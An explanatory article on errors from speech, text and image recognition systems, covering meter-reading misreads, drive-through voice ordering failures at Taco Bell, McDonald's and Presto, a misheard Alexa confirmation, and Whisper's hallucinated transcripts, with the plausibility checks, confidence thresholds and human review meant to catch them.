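# Absurd and low-confidence outputs from speech, text and image recognition, and the checks needed before acting on them

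## Recognition errors and the checks that precede an action

A recognition system is software that turns sound or an image into text, a number or a label. Speech recognisers produce a transcript from a recording, optical character recognition (OCR) produces text from a picture of a page or a display, and image detectors mark objects in a camera frame. Language models that extract named values, such as a total or a date, from a document also count as recognition systems here. All of these systems make mistakes, most of which do little harm while someone can still see and correct the output. The harm comes at execution, the step at which a recognised value takes effect, as when a kitchen starts an order, a nurse gives a drug, a bank moves money or police set out. The danger of a recognition error depends a good deal on the checks made between the output and that step.

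### From a photograph to a bill

In an invented example, an electricity meter displays 1,482.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh), up from 1,182.7 a month earlier, so the household has used 300 kWh. The utility's software processes a photograph of the display, misses the decimal point and returns 14,827. People also have trouble with digits after the decimal point. In *How to read your gas or electricity meter*, the British charity Citizens Advice tells households with digital metric gas meters to write down the numbers before the point and ignore those after it.

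The first check is whether the photograph is legible. *Towards Image-based Automatic Meter Reading in Unconstrained Scenarios* (Laroca, Araujo and colleagues, 2020) describes a meter reader that sorts displays into legible and illegible before it reads any digits. In testing, it filtered out 989 of 1,000 illegible displays. The invented photograph would pass this check because it is sharp.

Recognition systems usually give an output, such as recognised text, a confidence score that estimates how likely it is to be right. The operator can set a confidence threshold, below which the software does not act on the output automatically. Here all five digits are correct and clear, so their scores may well be high, and 14,827 would probably pass the threshold. The error is a mark that the software missed, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out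 that objects a detector misses have no confidence score.

The number then enters a database field, where software can run a plausibility check (or sanity check), which tests the value itself against limits, arithmetic or other records. Some of these tests would miss this error. Laroca and colleagues suggest that a reading should never be lower than last month's, and 14,827 passes that test. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), in *Standards for Validating, Editing, and Estimating Monthly and Interval Data*, requires the number of digits to match the meter. That test catches the error if the utility's records give this meter four whole digits, but not if they give it five digits in all. The CPUC's test for decimal places covers only on-site readings of peak demand. Its usage test does catch the error, because it requires average daily use to be between 40% and 200% of the same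 customer's figure for an earlier period. For a household that normally uses 300 kWh, the range is 120 to 600 kWh, and the misreading implies 13,644 kWh.

Under the CPUC's rules, a reading that fails this test can be verified by an identical second reading taken at essentially the same time. That makes sense for a person who glanced at the dial too quickly, but a program that processes the same photograph twice is likely to repeat its mistake, so the second reading needs to come from a new photograph or a person.

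The last chance to catch a misread meter is before the bill goes out, and the Washington State Auditor's Office recommends in *Best practices to ensure accurate billing from meter-read data* (2023) that someone follow up unusual readings by then. This is human review, in which a person compares the output with the source before execution, and anyone who opens the meter photograph will see the decimal point. But a failed check does not always stop the bill. The billing software described in Oracle's *High / Low Checks* flags an out-of-range reading but still uses it unless an operator disallows it. Automatic payment then removes the customer's chance to refuse a wrong bill, whatever caused the error. In August 2026, a billing error at the public utilities department in Richmond, Virginia, led to an automatic withdrawal of roughly $60,000 from a restaurant owner's bank account (Jones, 2026,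 *Richmond restaurant owner says a DPU billing error automatically pulled $60,000*).

### Where an output and its score come from

A speech recogniser cuts the recording into short slices, and a neural network estimates which pieces of text fit them. The program then picks a sequence that scores well as a whole, given the words around each piece. This score depends partly on a language prior, the model's expectation of which words or characters are likely, independent of the sound. The prior helps the program recognise mumbled words, but it can also cause it to replace a rare word with a common one. Confidence scores usually come from the probabilities of the chosen pieces. A high confidence score means that no other text came close in the model's calculation, which is weaker evidence of a correct transcript when the choice depended more on the prior than on the sound.

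OCR starts by finding the text. Laroca and colleagues' meter reader uses one network to locate the counter, another to find its four corners so that the software can straighten a slanted picture, and a third to locate and classify the digits. Each digit's score reflects how strongly the network favours that class. Many OCR programs process a whole line at once and use a language prior, much as speech recognisers do. This helps with words because the neighbouring letters narrow down what a smudged letter could be, but neighbouring digits give almost no information about a smudged digit.

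An image detector draws boxes around parts of a picture and gives each box a label and a score. Software then discards boxes that score below a cut-off. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that common evaluations fix this cut-off at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more objects.

A language model that extracts fields receives the page image, or text from an OCR program, and writes each value as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words), each with a probability. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) derives a field's score from these probabilities and gives a page the score of its least confident field. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) tests two other measures, a confidence figure stated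 by the model and the share of five repeated runs that agree. All of these measure the model's own consistency, which can be high even when its output is nonsense. According to *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), a strong language model working from unreadable source material produces high-probability tokens from OCR noise. The OCR program's score for that spot on the page was the better warning.

### Misreadings, inventions and mistaken inputs

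The lost decimal point is a misreading, because the meter was right and the software misread it. A hallucination is output that corresponds to nothing in the recording or image. For dictation software, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) counts as hallucination both text produced from a clip that contains no speech and a short stock phrase that replaces everything the speaker said. Sometimes the system reads the input correctly, but the input itself is absurd or mistaken, as when the photograph shows the neighbour's meter or a clerk has typed an extra zero on the form.

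These situations call for different checks. When the clerk has written an extra zero, the confidence score is justifiably high and the output matches the form. A reviewer can catch the error only by checking the number against another source or asking the person who filled in the form. A hallucinated sentence, however, may seem sensible in the transcript, so the reviewer needs to play the recording to find that nobody said it.

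Outputs also differ in how wrong they look. An absurd value is one that general knowledge or a simple limit shows to be almost certainly wrong or unintended. A plausible error is a wrong output that looks normal. If the software had read 1,482.7 as 1,462.7, the reading would have passed every test described above, and the household would have received a bill for 280 kWh instead of 300.

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a plausible error of this kind in a comparison of three automated agents that negotiate freight rates by phone. Each agent received the same recordings of a haulier. In one line, he says he was thinking of eighteen thousand pesos, "no, eighteen thousand five hundred". Two of the agents used a separate speech recogniser, which dropped the "five hundred" in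 20 of 26 calls. The language model used the transcript and continued the negotiation with 18,000.

The shipper's ceiling in that test was 21,000 pesos, and both sums are below it. A limit rejects unacceptable amounts but can't show which acceptable amount the speaker said. Tightening it blocks right answers along with wrong ones. To catch a plausible error, someone has to check the amount against the recording or an independent record, or ask the speaker.

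Whether an error looks plausible or absurd, though, depends on what the value is compared with. A reading of 14,827 is ordinary for an older meter and looks absurd only next to this customer's history. The more data a utility has for comparison, the more of these otherwise plausible errors it can recognize as absurd.

### What each check needs in order to work

A confidence threshold needs calibrated scores, which match actual accuracy, so that nine in ten outputs scored 0.9 are right. Without calibration, a threshold of 0.9 does not guarantee any particular accuracy, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* reports that detectors built on deep neural networks are inherently miscalibrated. Calibration must also hold for the whole output being acted on. If each of five digits has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole reading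 has a chance of 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Similarly, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) notes that a well-calibrated token score does not by itself give a calibrated score for the page. A threshold also does not carry over exactly to new material. In the Bengali land records study, a threshold chosen to give 99% accuracy on one set of pages gave 98.7% on another, where 70% of the pages passed it.

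Rejection means that the system gives no answer and instead sends the item to a person or asks for a new input. Designers have to build it in, because machine learning models otherwise always make a prediction, even when it is likely to be inaccurate (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, 2021). The survey separates rejection for ambiguity, where an input sits between two answers (a meter digit halfway between 4 and 5, say), from rejection for novelty, where the input is unlike the training data. Laroca and colleagues measured the gain for meters. Their system read 95.87% of displays correctly on average; rejecting the least confident 5% raised accuracy on the rest to 98.12%, and rejecting 15% raised it to 99.03%. If a utility with 100,000 meters rejects 15%, someone must retake or check 15,000 photographs every month for rejection to work.

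A plausibility check needs limits that fit the individual case, and it must block the action when an output fails. The Washington State Auditor's Office recommends that utilities vary their limits by season and suggests setting them as a percentage of usage, so that small and large accounts are equally likely to be flagged. It also tells utilities not to adjust the limits to suit the workload.

Read-back means repeating the recognised value to the person who gave it and waiting for confirmation. It can catch plausible errors, since the speaker knows what he said, but only if he hears the value and his answer is a response to it. Popoca Moran and colleagues saw read-back fail in a call where the haulier had asked for 18,000 pesos. As the agent began to say that it could raise its offer to sixteen thousand and something, a recorded "ok" played over its voice, of the kind people say to show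 they are listening. The agent broke off and registered a deal at 16,500. Its log contained the full message, including a closing question about whether the haulier agreed, followed by "Ok", although the haulier had never heard the question. An "ok" spoken over the agent closed a deal in 5 of 30 calls with the two agents that used a separate recogniser, and in none of 15 with the third.

Human reviewers need the source in front of them, enough time, and the authority to stop the action. Some errors remain even after review, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* includes them in its calculation, which is one reason no single threshold suits every field.

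### Why average accuracy hides the errors that matter

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. If a doctor dictates a 200-word note and the only error is "40 mg" in place of "10 mg", the error rate is 0.5%. The rate would be the same if the only error were a missing "the". Mansoor and colleagues give a similar example for whole sentences. In a dictation of eleven sentences of similar length, a rate of 9% could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or one entire sentence missing from an otherwise correct text.

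The words that a decision depends on can also be harder to recognize. The three freight agents got 6.03%, 4.93% and 1.47% of words wrong, but 13.01%, 12.61% and 2.86% of amounts. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 speech recognition systems on 300 workplace recordings full of exact values such as phone numbers, file names and sums. The system with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, came twelfth at getting these values right. The system that did best on them recovered 91.8%, but with about five values per recording, it still got at least one wrong in 31.3% of recordings.

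Some researchers now count particular errors separately. *Beyond WER* (2026), a test of software that writes clinical notes, measures negations separately because "no fever" and "fever" differ by a single word. Counting exact values also singles out particular errors, but Baumgartner and colleagues concede that their measures still don't account for consequences, so a wrong dosage and a mistyped name each count as one error.

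## An order for 18,000 cups of water at a drive-through

In August 2025 Taco Bell, an American fast-food chain, said it was reconsidering where to use the software that takes spoken orders at its drive-throughs. More than 500 of its restaurants had the software by then. Some customers had complained of glitches or felt uncomfortable with it, and others had played jokes on it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch*. One customer jokingly ordered 18,000 cups of water. The speech recogniser seems to have recognised the order correctly, since the customer did ask for that number. Headlines suggest that the system accepted the order, but descriptions of the video suggest that it didn't.

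### What the video shows

The clip is titled "How to Bypass AI". IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* reports that a customer calmly asks for 18,000 water cups and the system connects him to an employee almost instantly. In Cybernews' *Taco Bell AI drive-thru rollout stalls after trolls order 18,000 water cups* (2025), the speaker sputters out before a worker comes on and asks what he wants. The BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* goes further and says the customer "seemingly" crashed the system. None of the three mentions staff starting to fill the order. The man appears to have named an absurd number to reach a human being.

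It is less clear why the trick worked. Someone may have programmed a maximum quantity, or the software may have failed to process the number and left staff to take over. Other clips suggest that the system may call an employee whenever it can't turn a request into an order. In The Daily Dot's *1,000 waters*, a man asks for a thousand waters and the system replies that it will get a team member to help. The Daily Dot also describes a woman who got the same reply to a crude joke, with no number in it, about what the food would do to her digestion. A fallback of that kind happens to stop an order for 18,000 waters, but it might not stop one for 60 tacos, which is an intelligible request.

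The supplier is uncertain too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1274* lists Omilia, a speech software company based in Athens, as an alleged developer of the system. Restaurant Dive, however, links the prank to a system that Taco Bell's parent company, Yum Brands, created with the chipmaker Nvidia and installed in about 500 restaurants. That number may be a target rather than a count, since Axios' *Nvidia and Yum Brands team up to expand AI ordering* (2025) gives about 500 as the target for all four Yum brands together. The accounts of the clip also don't establish which restaurant it shows or when the customer filmed it.

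Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal about the software: "Sometimes it lets me down, but sometimes it really surprises me." He thought employees might do better than the software at busy restaurants with long queues, and said the company would advise restaurants when to use it and when to monitor it and step in. Taco Bell also said the system had successfully processed two million orders. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of failed orders and a definition of success.

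In another clip in the BBC's report, a man orders a large Mountain Dew, and the system keeps asking what he will drink with that. The Daily Dot's *‘100% valid crash out’* (2024) covered what seems to be the same exchange in November 2024, when it was already on TikTok. One large soft drink is a normal order, so a limit on quantities would not help here. The software lost track of the conversation, and a simple rule that calls an employee after the second identical question would have spared the customer further repetition.

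### Misheard and inflated orders at McDonald's

At McDonald's, the software turned customers' ordinary requests into strange orders. *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* (Morris, 2024) reported that the company began testing automated order-taking with IBM in 2021, and that the test had reached more than 100 restaurants when McDonald's ended it in June 2024.

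*McDonald's new A.I. ordering system isn't going exactly to plan* (Pringle, 2023) describes two videos from the test. In one, Ren Adams says she wanted a hash brown, a sweet tea and a Coke. While she was ordering, a car pulled up in the second lane, and a Diet Coke from that lane appeared on her screen. When she told the system the Diet Coke wasn't hers, it gave her nine sweet teas. In the other, a woman asks for a large water and a cup of ice cream and sees cream, ketchup and butter added to her order. The system asks which toppings she would like, she answers "None, nothing, nada!", and a caramel sundae appears.

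These errors probably arose in different ways. The recogniser may have transcribed "Diet Coke" correctly, in which case a high confidence score would have been justified, but the words were assigned to the wrong car. The nine teas resulted from a correction, so the error could be in the transcript or in how the software then changed the order. Butter could be a misheard word or a hallucination. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* reports that unnamed sources told CNBC the system also had difficulty with accents and dialects.

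Both customers saw the errors on the screen before they paid, and both drove away. The display let them check the order, as a read-back would, but they had no good way to correct it, because each objection went through the same software that had made the error. ABC News describes a third video, in which the system keeps adding orders of chicken nuggets while the people in the car laugh and ask it to stop. A read-back is useful only if customers can reject an error even when the recogniser fails, for example by pressing a button beside the screen or by objecting to an employee who can hear them.

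McDonald's gave few figures. In 2021 its chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said that the system was 85% accurate in the restaurants using it and that staff at ten Chicago locations were taking just 20% of orders. If he meant whole orders, about one in seven was wrong. That may be no worse than usual. A study by the research firm Intouch Insight, cited by Entrepreneur, found that up to 14% of drive-through orders in 2023 were inaccurate, though the two figures may count different things. When the test ended, McDonald's declined to comment on accuracy.

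### Checks between the speaker and the kitchen

In a typical ordering system, a speech recogniser turns the sound from the microphone into text. A second program, often a language model, matches the text to menu items, works out the quantities and any changes, and puts the items in a basket, which the customer may see on a screen or hear read aloud. Once the customer agrees, the order goes to the till and the kitchen. Cooking is the execution step, although some kitchens may start before the customer has finished speaking.

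A wrong quantity can enter at any of these steps. The recogniser can write "fifteen" for "fifty". The second program can attach a number to the wrong item or find a number where there was none. One Taco Bell customer quoted by the Daily Dot ordered two different dishes, asked for onions on the second, and got three of that dish. The software can also add a new line to the basket when the customer meant to replace an old one.

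The obvious defence against an order for 18,000 cups of water is a maximum quantity per item. It has to apply to the whole order, because a limit on each addition would still let a customer add chicken nuggets ten at a time. A limit on the total bill would stop an order like the one at McDonald's in which, according to the BBC, the nuggets came to hundreds of dollars, but it would not stop the cups if the restaurant gives water away. The software can also compare the number of cups ordered with the number in stock. Omilia says that its product adapts to each restaurant's stock levels in real time, but a program can do that just by hiding sold-out items, which would not stop the order for cups.

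When an order fails one of these tests, it is usually better to pass it to an employee than to refuse it, since someone may really want 60 tacos for a party. The employee needs only a few seconds to ask, so a restaurant can set a low limit. Hard limits on money transfers are more difficult to set, because many firms routinely make large payments and a delay can be costly.

Suppose a restaurant limits each order to $150 and 25 of any one item. Tacos cost $2 each, water is free, and the restaurant has 2,000 cups and the ingredients for 400 tacos. One customer asks for 18,000 waters, and the system records the order correctly. Another asks for 50 tacos but the system records 15, and a third asks for 15 but it records 50.

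| Check | 18,000 waters, heard correctly | 50 tacos, heard as 15 | 15 tacos, heard as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 25 of one item | Stops the order | Misses the error | Stops the order |
| At most $150 per order | Misses it ($0) | Misses the error ($30) | Misses the error ($100) |
| No more than the stock | Stops the order | Misses the error | Misses the error |
| Read-back to the customer | Misses it if he says yes | Works if he notices | Works if he notices |

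If the system had recognized the second customer's order for 50 tacos correctly, the order would have exceeded the limit and an employee would have asked him about it. The system instead registered a number below the limit, so nobody asked. A maximum of 10 would catch this error, but it would also send every genuine order for a dozen tacos to an employee.

The confidence score might help with this order. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, and if the recogniser gives them similar probabilities, a system that can reject ambiguous input will ask the customer which he meant. But small orders are more common than large ones, so a language prior trained on real orders makes 15 more likely and may raise its score above the threshold for acceptance.

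The remaining check is the customer himself. If he has just said "fifty" and hears "fifteen" read back over the noise of his engine, he may well think the system got it right. He is less likely to mistake the figure 15 on a screen, or "one five" read aloud. He could also catch the error from the price, since he expects to pay $100 and sees $30. If he misses that too, he will probably notice at the window that the bag is too small, and the kitchen will have to make 35 more tacos while he waits. Few of the errors in later cases are so easy to correct.

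### How often people stepped in

Drive-through software can look more accurate than it is when people correct its work out of sight. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued an order against Presto Automation, a California company that sold a voice ordering product called Presto Voice. Presto consented without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the product worked. The first version built on Presto's own technology went into restaurants in September 2022. It turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to off-site agents, including some in the Philippines and India. The agents entered every order by hand, and the system then played a spoken confirmation to the customer. In June 2023 Presto began piloting a more advanced version that could complete some orders without an agent, but agents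 still had to enter about 70% of all orders through at least December.

Presto, however, told investors in five registration statements that its product eliminated human order-taking, and it reported that restaurants completed more than 95% of orders without "intervention". That rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed entirely by an agent in Manila could count as automated. In January 2023 one Presto executive objected internally that the company was advertising accuracy above 95% while people processed all the orders. In December 2023 Presto disclosed that restaurants using its own technology completed an average of 85% of orders without help from their staff, and that only certain locations reached 95%.

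The agents could catch absurd errors, since anyone who reads "18,000 water cups" will stop before entering it. But the SEC describes agents who worked from the displayed text, and an agent who sees "15 tacos" and can't hear the recording has no reason to suspect that the customer said 50. Only the spoken confirmation protected against a plausible error like this, and it depended on the customer noticing the mistake.

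Presto's chief executive later argued that the agents stepped in too often, which hid what the software could do and kept it from learning from unusual orders. Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* reports that the company planned to test a version without the agents and warned the participating restaurants that it would probably perform worse at first. Customers at those restaurants would have to deal with the early mistakes.

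### Taco Bell's expansion in 2026

Taco Bell kept using voice ordering after the doubts of August 2025. The chain renewed its agreement with Omilia in 2026, when the supplier's software was in more than 890 US restaurants across 38 states. By August 2026, more than 900 Taco Bell restaurants had voice ordering, according to *How KFC and Taco Bell's top technologist is embracing AI and automation* (Kell, 2026). Yum's technology chief, Jim Dausch, told Kell that the system had been a "learning journey" and that the company had made changes to smooth the handoff between software and staff.

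Most of the performance claims come from companies with something to sell. Omilia says that its system takes orders at least as fast as employees, that customers complain no more than at other Taco Bells, and that the software converses "without hallucinations". Its announcement contains no accuracy figure. In 2025, when the software was in 600 restaurants, Yum executive Chris Turner offered an anecdote. He said he had listened on a headset for an hour and a half to two hours, and only one conversation had needed an employee's help, according to CX Dive. Popeyes UK reported 97% accuracy from its own pilot.

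In 2025 Intouch Insight, an outside firm, sent mystery shoppers to three American chains. Employees intervened on 22% of the 120 visits where the shoppers confirmed that software was taking the orders. The rate was 30% at Taco Bell, 33% at Wendy's and 3% at Bojangles, a chicken chain. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* reports these figures, but it reads much like an advertisement for Hi Auto, the supplier to Bojangles. The overall rate equals the plain average of the three, so each chain probably received about 40 visits, which would make the Bojangles rate a single intervention. The gap between Bojangles and the other two is still too wide to be due to chance, but the exact percentages could easily change in a larger sample.

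A mystery shopper can hear an employee break into the conversation but can't detect an agent typing in another country. The SEC order is relevant here because Hi Auto also supplied the technology for Presto's largest customer, and Presto's executives understood that human agents supported the system to some extent. That was in 2021, and the arrangement at Bojangles may be entirely different.

Another problem with intervention rates is that an intervention isn't necessarily a failure. The handover after the order for 18,000 waters was the right outcome, whatever caused it, but it would count against Taco Bell in a survey like this, while the order for 50 tacos that became 15 would count in its favour if no employee noticed. To judge the software, a restaurant would also need to know how many of the orders that no employee touched were wrong, and neither Omilia's announcement nor the mystery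 shoppers' figures include that.

### A confirmation that nobody gave

A read-back also fails if the system mishears the answer. This happened in 2018 to a family in Portland, Oregon, with an Amazon Echo, a loudspeaker that responds to spoken commands after it hears the name "Alexa". AP's *Amazon* (2018) recounts that one of the husband's employees, in Seattle, told the family he thought someone had hacked their device. He had received a recording of them talking about hardwood floors.

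Android Central's *An Amazon Echo sent someone's private conversation to one of their contacts* (2018) reproduces Amazon's explanation, which involves four mishearings in a row. The Echo woke up when it misheard a word in the background conversation as "Alexa". It then misheard more of the conversation as a request to send a message, and asked aloud, "To whom?" It matched the talk that followed to a name in the family's contact list. Finally, it asked whether that name was right, and misheard something in the conversation as "right".

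The design looks careful, because the device asks two spoken questions before it sends anything. The four mishearings were not independent, however. If they had been, and each had a chance of one in a hundred, all four would occur together once in a hundred million attempts. After the false start, each further step was much more likely than its own error rate would suggest, because the family was talking and evidently did not notice the questions, so the device kept treating their conversation as answers. The third step needed only a sound that resembled a name in the list, and the fourth needed only "right", which people say often.

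The freight negotiator that took a haulier's "ok" for consent failed in a similar way, although the haulier had actually used the word. Some recognisers can produce words when nobody is speaking, so a device may register a false yes even in silence. A device can ask for an answer that is unlikely to occur by accident, such as the recipient's full name, and treat everything else as a no. Asking for a tap on a phone is safer, because background conversation can't trigger it. Amazon said it was evaluating options to make such a case "even less likely", but didn't name any.

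At a two-lane drive-through like the one where Ren Adams ended up with a stranger's Diet Coke, a "yes" from the next car could also confirm an order by mistake. But an employee still takes the money and hands over the bag, and could notice the error. When the Echo wrongly registered a "yes," no one checked the message before it was sent, and the family learned what the device had sent only when the recipient contacted them.

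## Sentences that Whisper added to recordings

Researchers have studied hallucination in speech recognition most closely in Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 for anyone to download and also offers as an online service. Newer recognisers are more accurate on many tests, but Whisper is still widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, large-v3, compared with 568,000 for its nearest open rival.

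### How silence becomes text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts. The software cuts a recording into 30-second windows and turns each into a chart of how strong each frequency is over time. The network's encoder condenses this chart into a set of numbers, and its decoder uses them to write the text one token at a time. At each step, the decoder calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the sound and the text so far, and the program normally picks a likely one. It stops when it picks the end-of-text marker.

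Whisper's decoder is a language model with sound as an extra input. When someone speaks clearly, the sound determines most of the words. In silence, noise or a long pause, the sound favours no particular word, and the decoder can choose one from the language patterns it has learned. Each invented word makes a fitting next word more likely, so the decoder can produce a whole fluent sentence that nobody said. OpenAI trained Whisper to output a special marker for stretches without speech, but used only a sample of those stretches. The decoder can also get stuck repeating a phrase, because a phrase that has already appeared twice is likely to come next. The program passes the text from one window of audio to the next, which helps with unclear words but can keep the repetition going.

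The text Whisper adds depends on its training data. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects reports from users whose silent audio was transcribed as subtitle credits. In Arabic, Whisper credited a translator called Nancy Qunqar, and in German it credited the broadcaster ZDF. Romanian transcripts ended with a reminder to like and subscribe. Subtitlers probably put such lines where nobody was talking, so the model learned to connect them with silence. OpenAI had a related problem during development. Whisper kept guessing the speaker's name because many of its training transcripts included one. Some further training on transcripts without names stopped this, but Radford and colleagues still listed "complete hallucination" among the remaining errors.

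### The 2023 test on 13,140 recordings

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured how often this happened with real speakers. They took nearly 40 hours of English interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The speakers retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group. They ran the segments through OpenAI's online service in April and May 2023.

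To find hallucinations, the researchers compared the April and May transcripts, since invented text tended to change between runs while correctly recognised words stayed the same. A program picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than a human transcript, and the researchers checked these by hand. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." The April transcript added softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the May transcript added sticks to dip in egg wash.

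"Careless Whisper" confirmed hallucinations in 187 of 13,140 audio segments, or 1.4%. Whisper transcribed each segment twice, and some segments had hallucinations in only one run, so 312 of the 26,280 transcripts, or 1.2%, contained them. The true rate was probably higher, because the search missed any hallucination that was identical in both runs.

The researchers judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful, meaning that the added words could do harm if someone relied on them. Nobody had acted on these transcripts. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and phrases typical of a video host or references to a website in 8%. When one speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people. When another recalled insisting that nothing was wrong with him,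 it added a mention of "quite a handicap". The knife might make a reader suspicious, but a mention of a handicap would seem plausible in a clinical note.

Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were a cause, because 41% of the average aphasia recording contained no voice, compared with 15% in the control group. But their evidence is fairly weak. Among speakers with aphasia, the voiceless share was 42.4% in segments with hallucinations and 40.6% in the others, and the control group's figures were just as close. In their regression, increasing the voiceless share from 15% to 41% raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, while ten more spoken words raise them by about 75%.

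The study also found that services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 segments, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the researchers had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the test would have missed a service that invented text in a different 1% of recordings.

When the researchers ran the 187 segments again in December 2023, only 12 produced hallucinations. Chance can't explain much of that drop, since 125 of the segments had produced hallucinations in both spring runs. The researchers credit an update to OpenAI's service in late November. In a random sample of 250 segments from the whole collection, they found one new hallucination. The 1.4% rate therefore applies to the service as it was in spring 2023, on short clips from English interviews.

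### "Thanks for watching" and other stock phrases

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, used recordings without any speech, so any word in the output was a hallucination. They ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence, and left out music because some of it might contain singing. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the files.

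The length of a file mattered more than the kind of sound. When the researchers cut or joined 200 sounds to set lengths, Whisper produced text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. It could also produce different text for the same sound at different lengths.

Whisper often added the same few phrases. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of the additions and "thanks for watching" another tenth, and the ten most common phrases accounted for more than half. Barański and colleagues used this pattern to build a filter that removes repetitions, then deletes every phrase on a list of known hallucinations. They listed only phrases that had appeared more than four times and were rare in ordinary English, because deleting every "thank you" would damage correct transcripts.

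To test the filter, researchers added noises before and after clips of real speech. Without any protection, the word error rate was 104.8%; it can exceed 100% because every added word counts as an error. The filter alone reduced it to 17.1%. A voice activity detector, which cuts out the parts without speech before Whisper processes the recording, reduced it to 8.0% alone and to 6.5% when combined with the filter.

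The list may have contributed little to the improvement, since loops made up about 70% of the errors that the researchers detected in the unfiltered transcripts. They also report that no hallucinations remained after filtering, but they counted only loops and listed phrases, which the filter is designed to remove. The list omits the most common hallucination, "thank you", and the texts that appeared only once, which made up about a third of all hallucinations. The filter would therefore miss an invented sentence about egg wash, and it would also delete "thanks for watching" when a video presenter really says it.

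Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala rebuilt the filter with their own list in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) and got much smaller gains. The filter lowered the share of clips for which Whisper produced text from 44.25% to 38.75% on one collection of non-speech sounds, and from 76.08% to 75.41% on another. A voice activity detector lowered the average across three collections from about 47% to 5.24%, and it rejected no audiobook clips as silence in their test. But speech in audiobooks is easy to detect, and a faint or slurred voice might be harder.

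### Three thresholds in Whisper's code

Whisper's open-source program has checks of its own. It calculates three scores for each window and compares them with default limits.

| Score | What it measures | Default limit | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | How probable the chosen tokens were | Below −1 | The program tries again |
| Compression ratio | How repetitive the text is | Above 2.4 | The program tries again |
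| No-speech probability | How likely it is that nobody speaks | Above 0.6 | The program drops the text, unless its average log-probability is above −1 |

An average log-probability of −1 means a typical token probability of about 37%. An ordinary sentence in OpenAI's *Create transcription* has an average of −0.29, or about 75%. Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* explains that the compression ratio is the length of the text divided by its length after compression. Repeated text compresses well, so it has a high ratio.

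The program favours the most probable text on the first attempt, then picks tokens with more randomness on each of up to five retries. According to a copy of the code published by My Interview Practice, the program keeps the last attempt even if it also fails. So the first two limits can only trigger another attempt, which may be no better. They never cause a window to be left blank or sent to a person.

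If Whisper writes "Thank you." twenty times over a silent window, the text is 219 characters long and compresses to about 21 bytes. The compression ratio is about 10, so the program tries to transcribe the window again. If the phrase appears only three times, the ratio is about 1.5 and the text passes. The average log-probability catches neither case, because after a few repetitions the next "Thank you" is almost certain and the average is close to zero. That high average also disables the no-speech check, so the program keeps the text even if the model gives a 90% probability that nobody is speaking.

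An older version of the code could also let loops of repeated text through. A high no-speech probability cancelled the retry because the program was expected to drop the window as silent, but the loop's high average log-probability then kept the window in. SemanticDiff's *Bugfix* records the correction, after which the program treats a window as silent at that step only if its average log-probability is low.

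The invented sentence about egg wash is harder to catch. It has no repetition, so its compression ratio is normal, and the no-speech probability should be low because the window contains speech. The invented words changed from one run to the next, so they may have been rather improbable, but the average also covers the words the speaker really said. If 20 real tokens average −0.2 and 10 invented ones average −2, the window averages −0.8 and passes. A score for each word would at least show where the text becomes doubtful, although a stock phrase such as "thank you for watching" may get high scores throughout.

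An optional setting skips long silences next to suspicious words, but it is off by default, according to Mintlify's documentation of the code. In the 2025 experiments, it reduced the word error rate on the noisy clips from 104.8% to 39.8%, but the separate voice detector reduced it much further. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program that companies use to run models for many users at once, offers none of the three thresholds.

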